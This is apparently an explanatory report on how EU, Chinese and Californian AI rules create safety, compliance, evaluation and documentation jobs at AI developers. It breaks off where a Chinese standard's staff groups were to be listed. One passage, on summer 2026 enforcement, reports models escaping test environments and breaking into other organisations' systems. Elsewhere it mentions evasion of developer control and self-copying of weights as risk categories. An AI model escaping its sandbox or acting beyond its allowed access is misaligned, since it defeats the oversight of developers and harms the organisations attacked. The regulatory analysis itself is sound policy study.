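# How AI regulation drives safety and compliance hiring in the EU, China and the United States

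## What compliance-driven safety staffing means

Compliance-driven staff are people an AI developer employs because a rule requires their post or their work, or because they reduce its legal exposure, meaning its risk of fines, lawsuits, market bans and investigations. The rules are recent. China's first regulation written for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came into force on 15 August 2023 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in China*). In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review,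 *California's SB 53*, 2026).

AI developers meet their legal duties partly by hiring people, often as "safety" staff, whose jobs can be very different. One person tests whether a model would help a user make a nerve agent, another checks that a chatbot gives the approved answer about Taiwan, and another writes reports for a regulator. An outsider who hears that a company has doubled its safety staff since a law passed therefore learns little about whether a disaster has become less likely.

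### From a rule to a job

A law can require a company to fill a specific post. Under the EU AI Act, a developer based outside the Union must generally appoint an authorised representative before it offers a general-purpose model there. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this representative as a person or organisation in the Union with a written mandate to carry out the developer's obligations on its behalf. The post would hardly exist without the rule, so the link from law to job is easy to see. However, the developer need not hire anyone, because an outside firm can hold the mandate.

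More often, a rule requires a piece of work and leaves the staffing to the company. According to China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship, a Chinese national standard for generative AI requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. The requirement doesn't specify a job title, but the company has to write the questions, put them to the model, judge the answers and replace stale questions for as long as the service runs. It might give this work to a new employee, an existing engineer, a contractor or another AI model, so the requirement can create several jobs or none.

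Penalties give companies a reason to hire for jobs that no rule mentions. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. If a compliance team lowered the chance of that fine by one percentage point, it would save Alphabet about €90 million in expected penalties, enough to pay a large team for years. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, so the same reduction would save $10,000 per violation, enough to pay one lawyer only briefly.

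That calculation is rough, because regulators seldom impose the maximum and violations can add up. A developer may also fear losing a market more than a fine, because the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. The incentive to hire also depends heavily on whether the company expects anyone to check. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. None of the Commission's early cases under that law ended in a fine within the first year, but Christoph says platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission opening proceedings. However, the unit that supervises the riskiest AI models is small, and a company that doubts it will be inspected has less reason to hire staff to prepare for an inspection.

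The same job can exist because rules require the post, because they require the task, and because the employer fears a penalty. A job can also predate the rule it now helps satisfy. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already voluntarily published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks. An engineer who ran the tests behind such a framework in 2024 may now be doing legally required work, although the law did not cause the hire.

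### Five kinds of work

The work that these rules call for, directly or through fear of a penalty, falls into five kinds:

- Catastrophic-risk work tries to prevent mass death or very large damage. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards that block dangerous uses, and alignment research, which seeks to make models act as people intend. It also includes the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run.
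- Content work controls what a model puts out. Staff filter training data, label examples, and test for and block answers that are illegal, offensive or politically forbidden.
- Documentation is the writing and keeping of records: technical descriptions, summaries of training data, incident reports, registration papers.
- Legal work covers advice on what the rules require, replies to regulators and defence in court.
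- Oversight means checking other people's work. Risk officers judge whether a danger is acceptable, and auditors examine whether the company followed its own procedures.

Job titles are a poor guide to which of these kinds of work a person does, because the kind depends on the purpose of the task and one person can do several. Red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model with hostile questions to find its failures, is catastrophic-risk work when the questions are about pathogens and content work when they are about national unity. Engineers who clean training data might use the same software to remove texts on chemical weapons and texts on forbidden political topics.

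Documentation is the hardest kind of work to separate from the rest. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for a Model Report on each of the most capable models. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025), the developer must use this report to justify its judgement that the model's risks are acceptable and support that judgement with a record of its analysis. Running the tests is catastrophic-risk work and writing them up is documentation, but the writing can also affect safety. CSET argues that a developer that must write down its limits before it tests a model will find it harder to loosen them when a launch date approaches. Christoph warns that enforcing the Act may instead produce paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement but gives nobody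 information they could act on.

### Three legal ideas of risk

Whether a rule pays for pathogen tests or for political ones depends largely on what its drafters meant by risk. In ordinary use, a catastrophic risk from AI is a risk of mass death or very large damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. SB 53 gives the phrase a narrower meaning. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, sets a threshold of harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The developer's model must contribute materially to that harm, and the risk must be foreseeable. The incident must also involve the model in one of these kinds of conduct:

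- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk must meet both the harm threshold and the conduct requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's plain-language guide, *California's SB 53*, lists them as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is. Bad medical advice that injures hundreds of people, one conversation at a time, is not a catastrophic risk under the statute. On the statute's wording, a cyberattack that a criminal directs at every step with a model's help isn't one either, because the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The statute also excludes falls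 in share value, lawful federal government activity, and harm from information that is available elsewhere in much the same form.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a threshold for deaths or financial losses. Article 3 ties the risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the technology advances. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

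That definition is broad. The Act's *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, mentions weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves, as well as discrimination, disinformation, breaches of privacy and the spread of illegal or false content. The Code narrows the field somewhat by requiring developers who follow it always to assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must then look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A European developer's "systemic risk" team could therefore include both a biologist and a specialist in discrimination.

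The word *ānquán* (安全), which is central to China's rules, can mean safety or security, depending on context. Concordia AI (2024) distinguishes the two English senses in *The State of AI Safety in China*: safety concerns the broad harm that AI systems could cause through accidents or misuse, and security concerns attacks on the systems themselves. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the Chinese word also covers content security, which aims to keep prohibited material, especially political material, out of training data and AI output. Content security does not fit neatly under either English word, because a chatbot that praises Taiwan's democracy neither injures anyone nor damages a server.

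The national standard with the 2,000 questions lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity and social stability". China Media Project examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped to write. Some tested whether a model recognises the advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. CSET (2025) surveyed Chinese standards for generative AI and likewise concluded that they reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable, although they also cover issues familiar in other countries, such as algorithmic bias and personal data.

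Analysts differ on how far the meaning of *ānquán* has shifted. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in the interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the party had mostly used the word for ideology, political stability and content, but had recently begun applying it to catastrophic risks too. His view gained some support in September 2025, when two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns about weapons knowledge in AI models and loss of human control. China Media Project is more sceptical of convergence with the West. Some Western analysts had seen common ground in a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, but ten of those companies also contributed to the standard that puts political security first.

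Both readings can be right because they rest on different documents. Framework 2.0 is not binding, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) itself describes control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules. A company's hiring will follow the binding rules more closely than the guidance. The balance could change fast, because Chinese standards bodies tend to turn guidance into standards quickly. Four months after the first version of the framework, they had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it.

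The three ideas of safety cover different things. SB 53 and the AI Act both cover whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, as does China's non-binding framework. Ranking job applicants by race can matter in the EU and China but falls outside SB 53. Only *ānquán* covers whether a model describes Taiwan as having democratised.

### Whom the rules bind

The regimes also differ in reach and in the authority behind them. The table shows them as of December 2026. California's law represents the United States because it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI.

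| Regime | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such a model in the EU, wherever they are based; further duties for models with systemic risk, at present those that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The Act is; the Code is voluntary |
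| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China | The CAC, alongside other ministries | The Measures are; Framework 2.0 is not |
| United States: California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | California's Attorney General, through civil lawsuits | Yes |

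A company that does not sign the Code is still fully subject to the Act. Meta had not signed as of May 2026, and Christoph expected non-signatories to face more requests for information. In China, a provider must file its model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch, so the filing procedure gives providers a reason to follow the standard on generative AI. CSET still found it unclear how closely companies rushing to release new models would follow such standards. SB 53's civil penalty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold, so smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53 but do not face the penalty.

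When each law starts to apply also matters for staffing. China's Measures apply once a service is offered to the public and do not cover research and development. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. SB 53 applies to a developer from the start of a large training run, and it also covers the risks of models that the company uses only internally.

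## Staff and duties required by EU law

The EU AI Act specifies almost no jobs that developers of general-purpose models must fill. Articles 53 and 55 set out tasks for these developers, and the Code describes who in the company should do them and with what resources.

Article 53 requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. According to CSET, Article 55 also requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against digital and physical attack.

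The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and this threshold largely determines how many employers need risk officers and evaluators. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the extra duties. In a statement accompanying the chapter in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the European Commission to narrow the group. The Commission still gave this threshold in a set of answers it updated in July 2026.

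The Code creates no obligations beyond the Act. Companies that sign it accept commitments, which the text divides into measures. The main staffing provisions are in Commitment 8 and Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk.

### Who answers for the risk

Measure 8.1 asks signatories to assign four responsibilities, and it describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient:

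- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent council. It supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk, lead the response to serious incidents and delegate parts of the job to managers below them.
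- Support and monitoring belongs to at least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, who conducts risk assessments and checks how the company handles the risks.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole system is adequate. An internal audit team supports this person, with outside auditors where appropriate.

The executive for support and monitoring may not also run research, product development or any other core business that could produce systemic risk. A head of product who also assessed the product's risks would be judging their own work, and would have a reason to find the risks acceptable because they gain from an early launch. The Code still requires the head of product to manage the risks, since they control what the company builds, but it assigns the checking to someone else.

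Other industries use the same division. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, compares it with "three lines of defence", a common model in risk management. In that model, the business units that take a risk manage it, a separate risk department checks them, and internal auditors check both. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, argues that a company benefits from having people who think only about risk, because a chief executive has to balance many considerations and can easily miss a danger.

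A large developer could give oversight and ownership to its existing directors and executives. It is more likely to need new people for the other two responsibilities, which require an executive with no stake in the launch and a team of auditors. Some companies may already have similar roles. Campos likened the oversight committee to OpenAI's safety advisory group and the monitoring executive to the person who runs Anthropic's safety framework, but still considered this part of the Code the biggest change from industry practice.

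Smaller companies can assign oversight to one board member and support and monitoring to one executive, and the board can review the system periodically instead of relying on an internal audit team. A start-up might therefore satisfy Measure 8.1 without hiring anyone.

Under Measure 8.2, the company's management must ensure that the people with these responsibilities have appropriate staff, money, computing power, and access to information. Measure 8.3 gives examples of signs of a healthy risk culture, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. According to Campos, the first three of the four drafts contained a firmer section on whistleblowing, but the last did not.

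### Evaluators inside and outside the company

Appendix 3.4 comes closest to a job description. It covers the teams that run model evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Each team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
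- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new.

The Code's four specified risks call for different expertise, so a developer needs several kinds of specialist, although it can borrow or contract some of them. Even a team of good software engineers would be poorly qualified to test whether a model helps people make pathogens, unless it included or consulted a biologist.

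The evaluators must also have "adequate staffing", enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code also requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, but doesn't specify how many people should work on the tests during that time.

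Appendix 3.5 also requires outside evaluators, except in two cases. They must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions.

The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Normally, the reference model has already been through a full risk assessment, and the AI Office has its Model Report. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. Campos gives the example of a company that releases a large model and two smaller ones together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, they require little extra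 work. The number of evaluators a company needs therefore depends more on its most capable models than on how many models it sells.

The second exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified outside evaluators but fails to appoint any. The developer must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and justify the exemption in its Model Report. This exemption could matter a lot if few organisations have the necessary skills.

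A count of developers' own staff would not include outside evaluators, who work for other employers. These evaluators also create work inside the company. After a launch, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, publish the criteria for choosing them and set up a procedure for them to disclose flaws.

Developers also need security specialists to meet Article 55's security duty. Signatories to the Code commit to protecting their models at least against insiders and against a hostile group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The protections it lists include a security team that watches for alerts and responds to breaches, background checks on people who could reach unreleased model weights, and regular inspections of data centres for intruders. Campos thought protection against insiders would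 be especially hard because the company has to assume that any employee may be compromised. A developer is exempt from these security measures if its model is less capable than one anybody can already download.

### Work that keeps coming back

Several duties recur for as long as a model is on the market, which gives developers a reason to employ permanent staff. The table lists the main deadlines under the Code.

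| Work | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First Model Report | By the model's launch in the EU; up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models, and whenever something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable |
| Review of the safety framework | At least every 12 months after launch, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it |
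| First report of a serious incident | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Within 14 days of a request, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay |

Developers can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if they will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. But launching models often doesn't save much work, because each new flagship model needs its own report.

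The developer must also base each update to the report on another full round of risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts that are still valid. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish both the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The same evaluators may therefore have to assess a model several times.

Incident reports are harder to plan for. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights. It has ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model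 was involved. These periods are set in days, not the business days used for many of the Code's other deadlines, so a developer needs someone who can respond at weekends.

The first report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow later. Someone also has to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Under Commitment 9, the resources for this work should match the severity of the incident and the model's part in it.

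Campos gave an example of how such work can be neglected when it is voluntary. After AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, they set up addresses where outsiders could report vulnerabilities. Campos recalled that someone later tested the addresses and found that almost none of the companies were fixing the problems. Campos blamed low priority rather than hostility to safety, and saw regulation as a way to make this work a higher priority. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that a legal deadline could lead a company to staff a task it had neglected.

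### Documentation and copyright work

The Code's other two chapters cover all general-purpose models, so they apply to many companies that don't need a chief risk officer or a biologist. Under the Transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form before launch. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the model's design, intended uses, training method, data sources, and use of energy and computing power. The developer must keep the form accurate, store it for at least ten years, and publish contact details for people who want to request it. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

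The Copyright chapter creates work for lawyers and engineers. A signatory needs a copyright policy that assigns responsibility internally. When it crawls the web for training data, it must respect paywalls and machine-readable refusals, and avoid sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. It must also try to stop its models from reproducing protected works, name a contact for rights holders, and answer their complaints fairly and promptly. A small developer could give many of these tasks to existing staff, but a company that receives thousands of complaints would need people to handle them.

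### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed the Code by August 2025, according to Campos, though xAI had announced that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. A Commission list of more than 180 signatories from August 2026 is for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Signing that code does not indicate whether a company employs risk officers or evaluators.

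If the developer of a model with systemic risk does not sign the Code, the Act's *Article 55* requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The developer could therefore organise its staff differently, but it would have to explain how its arrangement meets the same duties. The Commission promises signatories a simple way to demonstrate compliance and enforcement that focuses on whether they follow the Code. CSET somewhat overstates this advantage by calling it a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators assume a company complies with the Act. Article 55 gives that presumption to companies that meet formal European standards.

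Until August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission can now fine developers up to 3 percent of turnover for breaching the Act's main duties. A developer also risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information, or fails to provide access to a model for testing, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This gives companies a reason to employ people to check answers before sending them to the Commission.

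The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets:

- One asked about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after launch. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
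- The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for those summaries and for an account of how the companies comply with copyright law.

The first set concerns the work of evaluators and security staff, and the second mainly documentation and legal work. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the Office expected companies to have already checked which rules applied to them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

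During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic models added to the pressure by breaking into other organisations' systems while under test. *EU-Kommission* (2026), in the German trade publication etailment, linked the Commission's requests to models that had escaped their test environments, and reported that the Commission was building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a ban on a model under the new powers. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year.

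It is uncertain whether the AI Office has enough staff to check all this. The Code's lead drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They found its staff excellent but too few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They also recommended higher pay and faster recruitment, on the model of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Accounts of the Office's first months of enforcement give no current headcount, so its progress towards those targets is unclear. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

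Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report their employer to the Office anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints against its developer. Even if the Office has few inspectors, a frontier developer that does not do the required work risks being reported by its own employees and customers.

### A compliance department for ChatGPT

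The EU's most explicit staffing rule for a chatbot comes from the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI assistant to be designated this way, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties.

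One duty is to set up a compliance function that is independent of the company's operations and has at least one compliance officer. Article 41, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the function's head to be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body. The company cannot remove this person without the management body's prior approval, and it must give their name to the regulators. The officers work with regulators, make sure the company identifies and reports its risks, organise the independent audit, advise managers and employees, and monitor compliance.

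The Digital Services Act's rules are stricter than the Code's. Under the Code, OpenAI could use another suitable arrangement instead of a monitoring executive, and that executive's job isn't protected in the same way. The Digital Services Act gives OpenAI no such choice, and its maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage.

The subject matter also differs. OpenAI must assess risks from illegal content and risks to children, mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Most of this is content and legal work, and it doesn't fully match the AI Act's duties, so Mondaq expects in-house teams to have substantial work identifying where the two laws overlap or conflict.

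The amount of work for OpenAI's compliance staff depends on which parts of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as well, because the law also covers "related systems". If the Commission agrees, compliance staff would have a much larger product to examine.

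The same question has already arisen over Grok, which the law covers through X's designation as a very large platform. That designation requires X to have the same kind of compliance function that OpenAI now has to set up. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although in her view the law required it. A legal duty to employ compliance officers therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will examine an obvious risk. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026.

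### Why the Code sets no staff numbers

The Code's staffing provisions may require very little. They call for "appropriate" resources, which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but they give no number, so "appropriate" could mean two people or two hundred. Even the Digital Services Act requires only "one or more" compliance officers.

The Code's introductory recitals give several reasons for flexible standards, although they don't discuss headcount directly. Effort should be proportionate to the risk, smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply, and methods change quickly. The drafters also wanted the Code to recognise it as progress when a developer can show equal or better safety by more efficient means. Requiring a fixed number of evaluators would work against this aim, because a company that automated its tests well would still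 have to employ people it no longer needed.

Campos adds that a goal is harder to game than a prescribed procedure. Each detailed measure in the Code serves a broader commitment, so a company can't satisfy the wording of one measure and ignore its purpose. If the Code required 50 evaluators, a developer could give that title to 50 junior employees. Under the present text, it would have to argue that those employees could competently test the model.

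The developer must also describe in its Model Report the resources it gave to its own evaluation teams and to outside evaluators, and the AI Office can ask for its record of the key decisions behind its risk management. The Office can therefore challenge a team that looks too small and compare it with teams at other developers.

Because the rule is flexible, it depends heavily on the regulator's judgement. Campos expected the least careful companies to do the least the regulator would accept, and doubted that the EU alone could bring them up to a good standard. Developers have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so the public can't check how well they comply. The Commission hasn't named the frontier developers it questioned in August, so outsiders can't yet tell how small a safety team it would accept.

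## Staff and duties required by Chinese rules

Chinese rules focus more on the people who label training data, check those labels and monitor a running chatbot, while the staffing provisions of the EU's Code mostly concern executives and evaluators. Most of the Chinese roles appear in a national standard that isn't legally binding. However, a company must satisfy the CAC before it launches a public chatbot, and the documents it submits cover much of the work the standard describes.

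### Duties under the Interim Measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set tasks for companies, several of which need people, but do not name a post that a company must fill. A company that uses human annotators, who label examples used to train a model, must write clear labelling rules, train the annotators and spot-check their work.

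The company has more duties after launch. If it finds that its service has produced illegal content, it must stop and remove the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. It must handle public complaints within its published time limits and answer people who ask to see, correct or delete their personal information. During an inspection, it must explain where its training data came from, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works. The engineers who built the model could answer those questions, but the company also needs someone to keep the records.

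The Measures set no fines of their own. They refer first to penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws do not cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

### Who must file, and what they submit

Companies must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a law firm's guide to AI compliance, Wang and Yang trace this phrase, which predates chatbots, to a CAC rule that covers forums, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and other channels for public expression. They advise companies to read the phrase broadly, because almost any information service for the public might qualify.

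A company that offers its own large model to the public generally goes through two procedures. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering The AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part I)* (2023), another law firm's guide, describes the older one, algorithm filing. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, covers both that procedure and the newer filing for large models. Together they give this sequence:

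1. The company registers itself in the CAC's online system and uploads a form about its responsibility for algorithm security. CAC staff must approve this information before the company can continue.
2. It files the algorithm. The form asks, for example, whether the training data includes foreign or personal data, and how the company finds and deals with harmful output. The company attaches a self-assessment of the algorithm's risks and a description for publication.
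3. It describes the product that uses the algorithm.
4. For the large-model filing, it obtains another form from the provincial CAC office, assesses the model itself and prepares the documents and test accounts.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If either is inadequate, the company revises it and resubmits.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents again and conducts its own technical review. A successful company receives a filing number, and an unsuccessful one has to file again.

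The filing for a large model contains a security assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, the rules given to annotators, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A company therefore has to produce them even if it would otherwise have managed content differently.

A company that builds its service on another company's filed model can use a simpler registration. The Guangzhou municipal government does not require a security assessment report for this registration. This leaves more of the assessment work with the companies that develop the underlying models.

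The time a filing takes is hard to predict. Under the algorithm rules, a company can file up to ten working days after its service starts, and the CAC has 30 working days to process a complete application. Zhong Lun found that even this older procedure could take more than two months because officials asked for revisions. The filing for large models comes before launch, so a slow filing can delay the product.

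### What the authorities test themselves

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. It found that algorithm filing was largely a formality, but that large-model filing could involve several rounds of official testing. The company might have to train the model further after each round, until the CAC was satisfied with its behaviour.

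Officials receive test accounts both with and without the company's additional content controls, according to the Guangzhou municipal government. This lets them see whether the model itself avoids a forbidden answer or a separate filter catches it. A company that relied entirely on keyword filters might do badly on the account without these controls, so it probably also needs engineers who can change the model's behaviour.

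The CAC doesn't publish its tests. Bit Wise's contacts all expected content security to be central. Some lawyers said the CAC had contracted the testing out to other organisations, which they did not name. If so, some of the jobs the filing system creates are at those organisations. The contacts disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents. Guangzhou's guide says the provincial office does test models, but practice may differ elsewhere.

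Experts also disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Bit Wise contrasts two accounts. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The official tests support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, but it doesn't publish rejections, and a company that falls short can revise its model and try again, so outsiders can't tell how much extra work a typical applicant has to do.

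Wang and Yang report that app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi and others refuse generative AI apps that lack an algorithm filing. In July 2024, officials in Chongqing ordered the operators of several websites to stop offering generative AI services that had not gone through assessment and filing. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with online platforms, so the staff who deal with the agency may have continuing work.

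### Posts in the filing forms and algorithm rules

The filing forms imply that a company has people in charge of algorithm security. *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from Sabio, which helps foreign businesses enter the Chinese market, says applicants must give information about the responsible personnel at the company level. According to Zhong Lun, the form uploaded in the first step should also describe the company's dedicated algorithm security department. The form must set out policies for self-assessment, monitoring, emergencies, ethical review and penalties for violations.

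A form can't show how much work that department does. Zhong Lun gives no minimum size, and a start-up might staff the department with existing engineers, none of whom work there full-time.

Article 7 of China's algorithm rules, which took effect in March 2022, requires companies to "allocate specialized personnel and technical support suited to the scale" of their services, according to *Translation* (2022) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The rules were written mainly for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a user, but Article 2 also covers algorithms that generate content. Article 7 is binding, unlike the national standard, but it doesn't specify a ratio of staff to users.

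The fine for violating Article 7 is small. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) and temporarily stop it from updating its content. That fine alone would hardly justify hiring an engineer. According to Wang and Yang, Guangzhou's Haizhu district pays companies up to 200,000 yuan for completing an algorithm filing. Access to the market is a much stronger reason to hire than either the fine or the reward.

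### Posts in the national standard

The most detailed staffing provisions are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is intended to support filing, testing and evaluation. It sets requirements for four groups of people:

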